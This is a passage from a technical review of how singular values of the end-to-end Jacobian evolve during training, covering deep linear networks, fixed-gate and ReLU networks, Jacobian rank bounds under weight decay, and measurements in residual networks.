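Take squared error and whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have unit variance in every direction. Up to a constant, the loss is $\frac12\|J-M\|_F^2$, where $M$ is the matrix of correlations between the desired outputs and the inputs, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The gradient is $G = J-M$. If $J$ and $M$ have the same singular vectors, the downhill slope along a mode is $s^*-s$, where $s^*$ is the target singular value. For two layers the law becomes

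$$\dot s = 2s\,(s^*-s), \qquad s(t) = \frac{s^*}{1+\left(\frac{s^*}{s_0}-1\right)e^{-2s^*t}},$$

which is a logistic curve starting at $s_0$. It reaches half its target at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s^*}\log\!\left(\frac{s^*}{s_0}-1\right).$$

For a starting value of 0.001, this gives times of $\frac12\log 999 \approx 3.45$ for a target of 1 and $\log 499 \approx 6.21$ for a target of 0.5. At a step size of 0.01, these are about 345 and 621 steps. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes $\log(81)/(2s^*)$, or 2.2 and 4.4 units of time respectively.

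Smaller initial singular values rise later but take just as long to rise. Starting from $10^{-6}$, the two singular values reach half their targets at times 6.9 and 13.1. At time 10 the first is 0.998 and the second is still 0.021, so the loss stays close to 0.125, the value it has when the network has learned only the first mode. By then the second singular value has grown by a factor of about 20,000 with little effect on the loss, so its smooth exponential growth appears in the loss curve as a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

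A third layer makes the contrast stronger. From a start of 0.001, the singular values reach half of the same targets at times 9.1 and 17.8, while the first still takes about 2.0 to rise from 10% to 90% of its target.

Saxe and colleagues compared the logistic curves with simulations that started from small random weights instead of aligned ones, on a task with 32 input patterns and tree-structured outputs. The curves approximated the simulations reasonably well. A tanh network also followed them roughly, though Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the task. The half-rise time depends on the logarithm of $s_0$, which varies between random seeds, as a later section discusses.

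### From saddle to saddle

If all the weights are zero, every layer's gradient vanishes because it contains the other layers as factors. The loss can still fall if the layers grow together, so this point is a saddle. Points where the network has learned the strongest few modes and has zeros elsewhere are also saddles. A network that starts with very small weights therefore passes near a sequence of saddles, and $J$ gains one large singular value between each saddle and the next.

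Jacot, Ged and colleagues proved the first stage of this process in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021). They fixed the width, multiplied Gaussian starting weights by a factor $\alpha$, and showed that as $\alpha$ goes to zero, gradient flow leaves the origin along a path on which every layer has rank one, then approaches a saddle of rank one. The result applies to any loss that is a convex, twice differentiable function of $J$ with a single strongest direction of descent at $J=0$. It holds with probability one for networks of up to three layers and with probability at least one half for deeper ones.

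They conjectured that the later stages follow the same pattern. This is hard to prove because the flow might approach the next saddle from a direction that doesn't lead out again, and because the loss has a more complicated shape around later saddles than around the origin. In a simulation with four layers of width 100 and a target of rank 3, the loss had three plateaus.

The time to escape the origin is of order $\log(1/\alpha)$ for two layers and $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ when $L > 2$. The balanced law gives the same scaling. When each layer starts at $\alpha$, the singular value of $J$ starts at $\alpha^L$, and integrating $\dot s = L\,s^{2-2/L}s^*$ from there gives an escape time of about $\alpha^{-(L-2)}/\big((L-2)s^*\big)$. Shrinking the initial weights of a five-layer network tenfold therefore makes the first plateau a thousand times longer.

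These results don't explain how randomly initialized weights become aligned with the task. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, solve a case in which the first layer starts with small, perpendicular random directions and the second starts at zero. While $J$ is tiny, $G$ is almost exactly $-M$, and the part of the weights along mode $k$ grows like $e^{s_k^*t}$. These growth factors soon differ enough to turn the singular vectors of $J$ towards those of $M$. This takes a time of order one, however small the starting weights, while $J$ needs a time of order $\log(1/\rho)$ to reach a visible size, where $\rho$ measures the squared size of the starting weights. The alignment is called silent because the loss does not change while it happens.

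At time $r\log(1/\rho)$, the network has learned as many of the singular values above $1/(2r)$ as its width allows. When the number of modes grows in proportion to the width, the separate jumps merge, and the network learns the spectrum continuously from the largest singular value down. Simulations with 500 inputs agreed with both time scales. In wide networks whose random weights are not tiny, each learned mode must also emerge from a bulk of random singular values, which a later section covers.

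### Large and unbalanced starts

Independent random weights are never exactly balanced, and gradient flow preserves their imbalance. If the weights start small, this imbalance matters little by the end of training. If two layers carry a mode with singular values $a$ and $b$, and $|a^2-b^2|$ is at most $\delta$, then $a$ and $b$ differ by at most $\delta/(a+b)$, which is about 0.005 when $\delta=0.01$ and both values are near one. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives a general bound of this kind and describes how the singular vectors of neighbouring layers align as their singular values grow. Jacot and colleagues find that the paths between saddles are exactly balanced in the limit $\alpha\to0$.

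At the scales people use in practice, $\delta$ is of order one, so this argument fails. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) sees no reason to expect balance in ordinary networks.

One kind of imbalance has an exact solution. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, treat two-layer networks with whitened inputs and

$$(W^2)^\top W^2 - W^1(W^1)^\top = \lambda I .$$

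For a mode with singular values $b$ in the second layer and $a$ in the first, this means $b^2-a^2=\lambda$. The product $s=ab$ changes at the rate $(a^2+b^2)(s^*-s)$, and since $(a^2+b^2)^2 = (b^2-a^2)^2+4a^2b^2$,

$$\dot s = \sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}\;(s^*-s).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ recovers the logistic equation. When $|\lambda|$ is much larger than $s^*$, the square root is nearly constant and every mode approaches its target like $1-e^{-|\lambda|t}$, so the plateau and the ordering of the modes both disappear. For example, with $\lambda=10$, modes with targets 1 and 0.5 both get halfway at $t\approx 0.07$, even if they start at zero.

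This is the lazy regime, in which the neural tangent kernel stays almost constant. With $\lambda=10$ and $s^*=1$, the second layer's singular value goes from 3.16 to 3.18 during training, and the first layer's goes from 0 to 0.31. Their product, the singular value of the end-to-end Jacobian, goes from 0 to its target of 1. Measuring only the second layer would miss most of this change, because its singular value grows by only half a per cent.

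The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the network's shape. When the input is wider than the hidden layer and the output, Dominé and colleagues find lazy training for large positive $\lambda$. For large negative $\lambda$, the kernel stays still at first and changes later, because the large first layer's initial input directions are wrong and the network eventually has to rotate them. In networks that widen towards the output, the same results hold with the sign of $\lambda$ reversed.

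The overall scale of the weights has a similar effect. Jacot and colleagues draw all initial weights with variance $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the width of the hidden layers, and measure the distance from these weights to the nearest solution and to the nearest saddle. As $w$ grows, the initial weights lie close to a solution if $\gamma<1$ and close to a saddle if $\gamma>1$. Both distances stay of order one at $\gamma=1$, which corresponds to μP, a scaling of weights and learning rates that keeps hidden features changing at any width.

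For $\gamma<1$, $J$ moves as if gradient descent acted on it directly, so depth no longer favours large singular values. In matrix completion, for example, networks were given 20% of the entries of a $30\times30$ matrix of rank one. Those with large initial weights learned matrices of nearly full rank that predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero. With small initial weights, the error on the missing entries approached zero. Training from small initial weights takes longer, however, because for $\gamma>1$ the plateaus grow longer as the network gets wider.

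### Orthogonal weights and learning time

Near the solution, the loss along a mode has curvature $L(s^*)^{2-2/L}$, and gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below two divided by this curvature. This limit contains a factor of $1/L$, which offsets the speedup from the factor $L$ in the balanced law.

Saxe and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink as the curvature grows. The factor $L$ then cancels, and the number of steps has a finite limit as depth grows. But depth adds little training time only if the singular values of $J$ start close to their final size. With a target of 1, raising a singular value from 0.001 to 0.999 takes a two-layer network 13.8 units of time and an infinitely deep one about 1,013. Starting from 0.5, the times are 6.9 and 7.9.

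Orthogonal weights meet this condition because all singular values of $J$ equal one at every depth. Square orthogonal layers are also exactly balanced. In a wide ten-layer network with independent Gaussian weights, a typical singular value is $e^{-5}$ by the earlier result, so the factor $s^{2-2/L}$ is $e^{-9}$. The law does not strictly apply to unbalanced weights, but it suggests that a typical mode would start about 8,000 times more slowly than with orthogonal weights.

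Experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, support this. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers of neurons, choosing the best of twenty learning rates at each depth. The number of training steps grew with depth when the initial weights were independent and random, scaled to preserve the average length of error vectors, but stayed nearly constant when they were orthogonal. The exact solutions do not quite explain this result, because the singular vectors of random orthogonal weights do not match those of the task and have to turn during training.

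### Correlated inputs, finite steps and activation functions

The balanced law holds for any differentiable loss that depends only on $J$, so it doesn't need whitened inputs, but the logistic curves do. With correlated inputs, the directions of $G$ usually shift as $J$ changes, and the modes interact. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes exact solutions for this case as generally intractable.

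The modes still separate if the inputs vary along the same axes as the task. Saxe and colleagues found this approximately true of MNIST. If the input variance along a mode is $d$ and the correlation with the output is $c$, then

$$\dot s = 2s\,(c-d\,s).$$

Each mode's singular value ends at $c/d$, but the speed depends on $c$ alone. Suppose one mode has final value 1 and input variance 0.25, and another has final value 0.5 and variance 1, so their correlations $c$ are 0.25 and 0.5. Starting from 0.001, the first takes 13.8 units of time to reach half its final value, and the second takes 6.2. The network learns the smaller singular value first, so the rule that the largest are learned first applies to the correlations rather than the final singular values.

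Finite steps do not conserve the imbalance between layers. For one mode in two layers, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the imbalance $b^2-a^2$ by $1-\eta^2(s^*-s)^2$, so moderately large steps make the layers more equal. Steps above the stability limit make the singular value oscillate around its target. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) analyses such steps in deeper networks, where they also shrink the imbalance.

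Training on random batches adds noise to gradient descent. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) derived an equation for each mode, assuming the weights are balanced and aligned. The noise in a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it, then dies away unless the training labels are noisy. In a six-layer network with five target singular values, the modes rose in the same order as under full-batch training but took longer. The qualitative predictions also held in experiments without balanced or aligned weights.

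Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, has a larger effect. For balanced weights, the penalty on a mode is proportional to $s^{2/L}$. With three or more layers, this penalty rises more steeply near zero than the error falls, so $s=0$ becomes a local minimum where a mode can get stuck. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained three-layer linear networks with two target singular values. Networks starting from random weights learned both in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). A network placed in the state with one learned mode stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before batch noise pushed it out. The second singular value then rose abruptly, as it would without weight decay, but only after the network crossed a barrier in the loss.

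The theory breaks down most when the network has nonlinear activation functions, because the Jacobian then differs between inputs and the loss is no longer a function of one matrix $J$. Gradient flow in a ReLU network without biases still preserves the difference between the squared lengths of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, but it does not preserve the full matrix equality that aligns neighbouring layers. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that when the weights are near zero, the leading part of every layer's update has rank one, as in the linear case.

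*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which deep ReLU networks also pass through several plateaus. It notes that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to linear ones. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has proved that the pattern of plateaus continues throughout training in deeper networks.

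Haas and colleagues prove that the law also holds for networks with fixed zero-one gates, provided that the masked matrices $D^lW^lD^{l-1}$ start balanced. Random weights do not satisfy this condition either, but the next section describes how a wide separation between singular values can replace it.

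## Gated and nonlinear networks: separation of singular values and alignment of their directions

The growth law for linear networks requires that one matrix $J$ describe the network at every input and that balanced weights align the singular vectors of neighbouring layers. Ordinary networks meet neither condition. Haas and colleagues keep the first by holding the gates of a ReLU network fixed. They drop the second, arguing that depth alone can align the singular vectors. In other theories the gates can differ between inputs or change during training, but the results are less about individual singular values and more about rank.

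### What freezing the gates leaves out

Haas and colleagues keep the zero-one gates in $J = W^L D^{L-1} W^{L-1}\cdots D^1W^1$ fixed throughout training and use the same gates for every input. A neuron with a closed gate then passes no signal forward and receives no gradient. Deleting these neurons leaves a deep linear network whose hidden layers have random widths. If half the gates are open on average, a layer of 128 neurons behaves like a layer of about 64.

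In a real ReLU network, inputs with different gates share the same weights. Let $J^a = A_l^a W^l B_l^a$ be the Jacobian at input $a$, split around layer $l$, and let $G^b$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the Jacobian at input $b$. As long as no gate switches, gradient flow gives

$$\dot J^a = -\sum_{l}\sum_b A_l^a (A_l^b)^\top\, G^b\, (B_l^b)^\top B_l^a .$$

When all inputs share one gate pattern, the matrices on either side of $G^b$ become $A_lA_l^\top$ and $B_l^\top B_l$. These have no negative eigenvalues, a property the linear growth law depends on. Inputs with other gate patterns contribute mixed products, which can increase or decrease a singular value of $J^a$.

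The gates can also change during training, and the Jacobian at an input jumps whenever one switches. Haas and colleagues define a version of their model with many gate patterns, which covers ReLU networks without biases if the assignment of inputs to patterns can change. But their growth law and training experiments use a single fixed pattern.

### Growth rates of gated products

Before training, frozen gates lose little: by Hanin and Nica's symmetry argument, independent coin flips can replace the gates at a single input. Haas and colleagues study such a product for Gaussian weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ and gates that open independently with probability $p$, excluding layers with fewer than $r$ open gates. The first $r$ singular values then have distinct Lyapunov exponents,

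$$\mu_i = \frac12\left[\log\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{N} + \mathbb{E}\,\psi\!\left(\frac{T-i+1}{2}\right)\right],$$

where $T$ is the random number of open gates in a layer. This is Newman's formula with $T$ in place of the width inside the digamma function $\psi$, averaged over $T$. The volume argument carries over because a gated layer sends perpendicular unit vectors to independent Gaussian vectors in $T$ dimensions.

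The classical theorem on Lyapunov exponents assumes invertible matrices, and a layer with closed gates is not invertible. Haas and colleagues state that the standard proof still works if the matrix product never becomes zero, but do not write out the adapted proof.

At width 128 with $\sigma_w=1$, the top exponent is $-0.004$ without gates and $-0.356$ with half the gates open, so the largest singular value of the gated product shrinks by about 30% per layer in the long run. The top two exponents differ by about 0.008, which implies a ratio of 1.08 between the two largest singular values after ten layers. A ratio of ten would take nearly 300 layers. Singular values far apart in the ordering separate much sooner, and the exponents imply a ratio of more than 30 between the 1st and the 33rd after ten layers.

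Real networks are shallow enough for a correction of order $1/L$ to matter. For the largest singular value $s_1$, one can find it by following a fixed unit vector $u$. The average of $\log\|Ju\|$ is exactly $L\mu_1$. In a very deep product only the part of $u$ along the leading input direction $v_1$ survives, so $\|Ju\|\approx s_1|v_1\cdot u|$, and $\log s_1$ exceeds $L\mu_1$ by $-\log|v_1\cdot u|$ on average. Haas and colleagues extend this to the other singular values using blocks of a random orthogonal matrix. Their expression works out to

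$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1L\log s_i\right] \approx \mu_i + \frac{1}{2L}\left[\psi\!\left(\frac{N-i+1}{2}\right)-\psi\!\left(\frac i2\right)\right].$$

The correction has the opposite sign in their theorem statement, but their proof gives the sign used here. The sign must be positive for $i=1$, because the largest singular value is never smaller than the factor by which the matrix stretches a fixed direction.

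The correction does not depend on $p$ or $\sigma_w$. It is positive for the upper half of the spectrum and negative for the lower half, so the singular values of finite products are more spread out than the exponents imply. At width 128 and depth 20 without gates, it raises the prediction for $\frac1L\log s_1$ from $-0.004$ to 0.149. This is closer to the value of about 0.100 given by the formula for the edge of the spectrum in very wide networks. It is too high because the derivation assumes well-separated singular values, and 20 layers are too few to separate them at this width.

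### How separation aligns singular vectors

The Jacobian can be split as $J=AB$, where $A$ contains the upper layers and $B$ the lower ones. If $A$ stretches one direction far more than the others, it maps almost any input to a vector along its leading output direction. The leading output direction of $J$ is then close to that of $A$ and depends little on $B$.

A two-by-two example shows the effect. Let

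$$A=\begin{pmatrix} s&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad JJ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}s^2&s\\s&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $s>1$, the leading output direction of $A$ is the first axis. The leading output direction of $J$ is 5.8 degrees from this axis when $s=10$ and 0.57 degrees when $s=100$. When $s=1$, $A$ is the identity and has no preferred direction, so $B$ alone determines the angle, which is 58 degrees.

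Haas and colleagues prove the general statement for a fixed $B$ and a sequence of matrices $A$ in which the ratio of each of the first $r$ singular values to the next one grows without bound. The first $r$ output directions of $J$ then converge to those of $A$, provided that the outputs of $B$, projected onto $A$'s first $r$ input directions, span all $r$ dimensions. For $i \neq j$, the overlap between the $i$-th output direction of $J$ and the $j$-th output direction of $A$ goes to zero in proportion to the ratio of the smaller to the larger of $A$'s $i$-th and $j$-th singular values. By the same argument applied to the transpose, the input directions of $J$ align with those of $B$ when $B$ has well-separated singular values.

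Neighbouring singular values separate slowly, so at ordinary depths each direction of $J$ should be spread over several neighbouring directions of $A$. Haas and colleagues measured this in random products without gates. They treated the absolute overlaps between the $i$-th direction of $J$ and the $j$-th direction of $A$ as a table of frequencies and computed the correlation between $i$ and $j$, which is 1 only if all nonzero overlaps lie on the diagonal. With $A$ as the upper half of the layers, the correlation was 0.26 at depth 2, 0.49 at depth 10 and 0.84 at depth 20.

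### The growth law without balanced weights

For a single gate pattern, the change in the $k$-th singular value of $J$ is

$$\dot s_k = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} u_k^\top A_lA_l^\top\, G\, B_l^\top B_l\, v_k .$$

Haas and colleagues now assume that, throughout training, the partial products $A_l$ have the same output-side singular vectors as $J$, and the partial products $B_l$ have the same input-side singular vectors as $J$. They also assume that the $k$-th singular value of a partial product of $m$ weight matrices is $e^{m\mu_k+\delta_k}$, where $\mu_k$ and $\delta_k$ can change during training but do not depend on which layers the product contains.

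Under the first assumption, each term of the sum reduces to the slope $u_k^\top Gv_k$ times the squared singular values of $A_l$ and $B_l$. These two products contain $L-1$ weight matrices between them, so their singular values multiply to $e^{(L-1)\mu_k+2\delta_k}$ for every $l$. Since $s_k=e^{L\mu_k+\delta_k}$, one can eliminate $\mu_k$ and obtain

$$\dot s_k \approx e^{(2+2/L)\delta_k}\; L\,s_k^{\,2-2/L}\,\big(-u_k^\top G\,v_k\big).$$

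This is the law for balanced weights times a factor that depends on $\delta_k$, which measures the mismatch between the output directions of the lower part of the network and the input directions of the upper part. Because of this mismatch, the $k$-th singular value of the joined product is $e^{-\delta_k}$ times the product of the two parts' $k$-th singular values. For balanced weights the directions match exactly, so $\delta_k=0$.

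The factor differs between singular values. For random weights of width 128, the $1/L$ correction gives $\delta_1\approx3.06$ and $\delta_2\approx2.36$ in the limit of large depth, which makes the factors about 450 and 110. At equal slopes, the largest singular value therefore has a fourfold advantage over the second beyond what the balanced law predicts. If training aligns the layers, these factors should fall towards one, but no theorem describes how $\delta_k$ changes.

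The theorems on growth rates and alignment do not prove the two assumptions, because the growth rates hold for independent random layers before training and the alignment holds in the limit of unbounded separation. Haas and colleagues say that they do not combine these results into a rigorous statement about training, and that they do not expect the assumptions to hold for products of only a few layers. For the shortest products, a second effect partly compensates for the missing alignment. The derivation only needs $A_lA_l^\top$ to be nearly diagonal in the output directions of $J$. A product of very few layers stretches all directions by more similar amounts, which brings $A_lA_l^\top$ closer to a multiple of the identity, and any such multiple is diagonal in every basis. In random networks of depth 20, they found that the matrix was closest to diagonal at the two ends of the network.

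### Experiments with fixed gates

Haas and colleagues trained a fixed-gate network with ten hidden layers of width 128 on MNIST, with half the gates open on average. They excluded from the measurements the extra first and last layers, which connected the hidden layers to the 784 pixels and ten classes. After training, the logarithms of the leading singular values of the partial products were still roughly linear in depth, as the second assumption requires. They had also split into two clusters, one well above the other. The output directions of the partial products matched those of the full product better than at initialisation, and the match extended to shorter products.

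The two clusters are weaker evidence for the theory than the straight lines, because with ten classes the gradient with respect to the hidden product has rank at most ten. Training could therefore change only a few directions at a time, regardless of depth.

A second network had ten layers of width 64 and learned a random linear map of rank 10 from 1,000 Gaussian inputs. Its leading singular values separated during training, and only the top of the spectrum moved far from its initial values. Haas and colleagues compared the largest singular value with the growth law, taking the slope $u_1^\top Gv_1$ from the training run and fitting one constant factor. The predicted curve matched the shape of the observed one, which suggests the unknown factor changed little for this singular value. But they did not test other powers of $s_1$ or the other singular values, so the comparison provides little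 evidence about the exponent $2-2/L$ or relative growth rates.

### Gates that differ between inputs

Unlike deep linear networks, gated linear networks have gates that vary with the input, as in ReLU networks, but these gates do not depend on the weights. In *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), each path through such a network learns like a deep linear network trained on the statistics of the inputs that use it. On the exclusive-or task, which no linear network can solve, the gated network's exact solution closely matched ten ReLU networks trained from small weights. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses the same framework to study feature learning in ReLU networks. The mathematics stays tractable because the nonlinearity enters only through which inputs use which paths, though in a ReLU network this depends on training.

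In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022) determine the limit of training for binary classification, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the weights, which then grow without bound, converge in direction. The limiting direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while classifying every training example with a margin of at least one.

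This theorem constrains how the Jacobians at different inputs relate to each other. It does not bound the rank of the Jacobian at any one input, which is already at most one because the network has a single output. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed gates, neuron $h$ contributes a vector $\zeta_h$, its outgoing weight times its incoming weights, and the Jacobian at an input is the sum of $\zeta_h$ over the neurons whose gates are open. For this network, the minimised quantity is $\sum_h\|\zeta_h\|$, which favours solutions where many $\zeta_h$ are exactly zero. If only five are non-zero, the Jacobians at all inputs lie in the same space of at most five dimensions.

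Lippl and colleagues also tested how much is lost by freezing the gates. They trained ReLU networks with 10 to 100 hidden neurons to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using up to 2,000 MNIST images. They then computed the theoretical solution for fixed gates, once with random gates and once with the ReLU network's gates from the end of training. The solution with learned gates classified new images better and agreed more often with the ReLU network, so freezing random gates misses a part of learning that matters for accuracy. Even with learned gates, the solution still differed substantially from the ReLU network, possibly because the trained network was not at the infinite-time limit or because learning gates and weights together changes the outcome.

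### Gates that move

For deep ReLU networks with moving gates, the theory reaches only the start of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* studies the fastest direction in which the weights can leave the neighbourhood of zero. Along this direction, the share of a layer's squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt l-c}$$

in layer $l$, for $l>c^2$, where $c$ depends on the data and the loss. The same bound limits how much the activation function changes the layer's pre-activations on the training data, so deep layers act almost linearly. If one layer had rank exactly one, the Jacobian at every input would have rank at most one, because the rank of a product cannot exceed that of any factor. The theorem itself concerns weights and activations, and it is weak at ordinary depths: with $c=1$, the bound drops below one only after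 layer 81.

The effect can appear much earlier in practice. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST from small weights, every layer had one dominant singular value after the first plateau, most clearly in layers four to six. A second one emerged near the end of training.

The early layers can behave differently from those of a linear network. The paper constructs a three-layer example with eight points on a circle, in which the gradients of the loss alternate in sign around the circle. The best escape direction with rank-one layers has speed 0.414, while a direction with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. In experiments, wider networks were more likely to escape along the faster direction.

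Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) follow a two-layer network throughout training in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*. The inputs are whitened, the second layer stays fixed, and the first layer starts as a small multiple of a matrix with orthonormal columns. They use only the initial weights and gradient to identify a block of the first layer with rank at most $2K$, where $K$ is the number of outputs. They then bound how far the rest of the layer can change in one step of gradient descent. The bound is small if the gradient has only $K$ large singular values and their directions stay close to where they started. In simulations averaged over ten runs, this block accounted for almost all of the change in the weights.

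This result for a weight matrix implies that, if the learned part of $W^1$ outweighs the small initial part, the leading input directions of the Jacobian $W^2D^1W^1$ lie mostly in the same $2K$-dimensional space at every input, regardless of how the gates differ. Xu and colleagues found that, in networks with 32 inputs and 4 outputs, the middle 24 singular values of the first layer and their directions changed noticeably less with smooth activation functions than with ReLU and its variants.

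### The rank of the Jacobian in very deep networks with weight decay

The strongest results about the Jacobian itself concern the minima of a loss with weight decay, whatever path training takes to reach them. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, proves that at every input where the network is differentiable,

$$\sum_k s_k^{2/L} \;\le\; \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{L},$$

where $s_k$ are the singular values of the end-to-end Jacobian and $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of squared weights and biases. The bound covers ReLU and its leaky variants, whose gates may differ between inputs and move freely. Balanced linear networks without biases attain equality, because each of their layers has singular values $s_k^{1/L}$.

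Every singular value of at least one contributes at least one to the left side, so the Jacobian at any input has at most $\|\theta\|^2/L$ such singular values. This bound is uninformative at critical initialisation, where a ReLU layer of width 100 has a squared norm of about 200, because a network of that width has at most 100 nonzero singular values. Weight decay can make the bound informative. In one of Jacot's experiments, a network with 13 layers of width 100 learned a function of rank 4, and $\|\theta\|^2/L$ ended at about 6.

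For a fixed function $f$, let $R(f)$ be the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of depth $L$ can represent it. As $L$ grows, $s_k^{2/L}$ tends to one for every non-zero singular value, so the sum turns into a count. This gives the lower half of

$$\operatorname{rank}_J(f) \;\le\; \lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{R(f)}{L} \;\le\; \operatorname{rank}_{BN}(f).$$

The Jacobian rank on the left is the largest rank of the Jacobian at any input. The bottleneck rank on the right is the smallest $k$ for which $f$ can be written as a map into a $k$-dimensional space followed by a map out of it. The upper bound holds because a network can compress its input to $k$ dimensions, copy the result through most of its layers at a cost of $k$ per layer, and expand it at the end.

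The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank can differ. Jacot gives a piecewise linear map from the plane onto two crossing lines. Its Jacobian has rank one wherever it exists, because the image is made of lines, but the cross cannot be mapped continuously into a single line and then recovered by another continuous map. A low-rank Jacobian at every input therefore does not imply a narrow bottleneck. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

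At a global minimum, very deep networks can end up with too low a rank. A function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set by sending the inputs to distinct points on a line. It follows that $\|\theta\|^2/L\le 1+C_N/L$ at the global minimum, where $C_N$ depends on the $N$ training examples, and

$$s_2 \le \left(\frac{1+C_N/L}{2}\right)^{L/2}.$$

With $C_N=10$ and 50 layers, the second singular value is below $3\times10^{-6}$ at every input. With $C_N=100$, the bound is about 25,000, which is too large to be informative. If the true function has rank above one, $C_N$ grows with the amount of data, because a curve through many scattered outputs needs large derivatives. For large data sets, there is therefore a range of depths at which the global minimum may have the true rank.

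Gradient descent need not find the global minimum. In *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, Jacot (2023) often saw it settle on too high a rank, but never saw it fit the data with too low a rank, even in very deep networks. Jacot's proposed explanation is that rank-one fits need a large Jacobian somewhere, which makes the minimum narrow and therefore unstable at large step sizes. In a task of true rank 2, deeper networks settled on lower ranks, and beyond 25 layers all the weights collapsed to zero.

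The 2023 paper also uses the Jacobian to constrain the layers' weights. Suppose the Jacobian at some input has rank $k$ and $\|\theta\|^2\le kL+c$. Then each weight matrix can be paired with a matrix that has exactly $k$ singular values equal to one and the rest zero, so that the squared distances within the pairs sum to at most $c-2\log(s_1\cdots s_k)$. If this bound is 10 and the network has 100 layers, at least half the layers have a squared distance of at most 0.2. Such a layer barely stretches or shrinks $k$ directions and shrinks the others nearly to zero. This would also produce two clusters of singular values, but the gates in the experiment by Haas and colleagues were fixed, and the weights there need not satisfy the theorem's bound.

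Skip connections seem to remove the reason for this bias, since a residual network can copy its input at no cost by setting every branch to zero. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, shows that the bias survives because of the linear layers at the input and output. For an infinitely deep linear residual network with two weight matrices per branch, the smallest possible penalty is a sum over the singular values of the end-to-end Jacobian. Each contributes

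$$\begin{cases} s & \text{if } s\le\lambda,\\ \lambda\,\big(1+\log(s/\lambda)\big) & \text{if } s>\lambda,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on the branches relative to the input and output layers. With $\lambda=0.01$, singular values of 0.1 and 10 cost 0.033 and 0.079, so the penalty depends mainly on how many directions the network uses. With $\lambda=10$ they cost 0.1 and 10, and the penalty is the sum of the singular values. For ReLU branches, Boix-Adsera finds that as $\lambda$ goes to zero the suitably scaled cost again lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank.

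## What is measured in trained residual networks and transformers

In theory, weight decay should make a deep network respond to only a few directions of its input, with or without skip connections. Measurements on trained residual networks support part of this prediction. Most were made only after training had finished, and they differ in whether they include the skip connection's identity term.

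### A plateau at one

In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) computed the layer-wise Jacobians of the residual blocks in two trained image classifiers, with 56 and 110 layers, on CIFAR-10 images. These Jacobians include the skip connection and the ReLU after it, so they have the form $D(I+R)$. In most blocks, a large share of the singular values were almost exactly one. The spectra for five images were nearly indistinguishable.

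A branch of low rank would produce such a plateau. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ gates are open and $R$ has rank $r$. Then

$$D(I+R)(I+R)^\top D = D + D\,(R+R^\top+RR^\top)\,D ,$$

and the last term has rank at most $2r$. At least $k-2r$ singular values are therefore exactly one, and $N-k$ are zero. By the same argument, multiplying the skip connection by a constant $\alpha$ should move the plateau to $\alpha$ without rescaling the rest of the spectrum. Rothauge and colleagues observed this when they scaled the skip connection of one block.

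The plateau also depends on the trained weights. Replacing a block's weights with random noise of the same norm removed the plateau, and an equal mixture of weights and noise gave the widest one. This may be partly because the mixture has a smaller norm. The average of two unrelated weight vectors with equal norms has only about 71% of that norm, and a smaller residual branch leaves the block closer to the identity.

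The Jacobian of a whole stage of 9 or 18 blocks no longer had the plateau, and a few of its singular values were very large. Towards the end of the last stage, random perturbations of an image shrank, while perturbations designed to cause a misclassification grew sharply because they had lined up with the leading singular direction.

### Residual Alignment

Li and Papyan left out the identity and measured the residual Jacobians $R_i$ themselves. Most of their networks had 16 residual blocks, each with two fully connected layers of width 512 or two convolutional layers. They trained them for 500 epochs on five image datasets and found a pattern that they call Residual Alignment. It has four properties:

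1. The hidden representations of an input lie at equal distances along a straight line.
2. The leading input and output directions of the residual Jacobians match each other, both within a block and across blocks.
3. In fully connected networks, each residual Jacobian has rank at most $C$, the number of classes.
4. The largest singular value of the $i$-th block is close to $1/i$.

To compare directions, they took the 30 leading left and right singular vectors of block $j$, $U_j$ and $V_j$, and computed $U_j^\top R_i V_j$ for every other block $i$. This matrix is diagonal if the two blocks share their singular directions, and it was close to diagonal for almost every pair. It was still close to diagonal when they swapped $U_j$ and $V_j$, so the leading output directions are also leading input directions.

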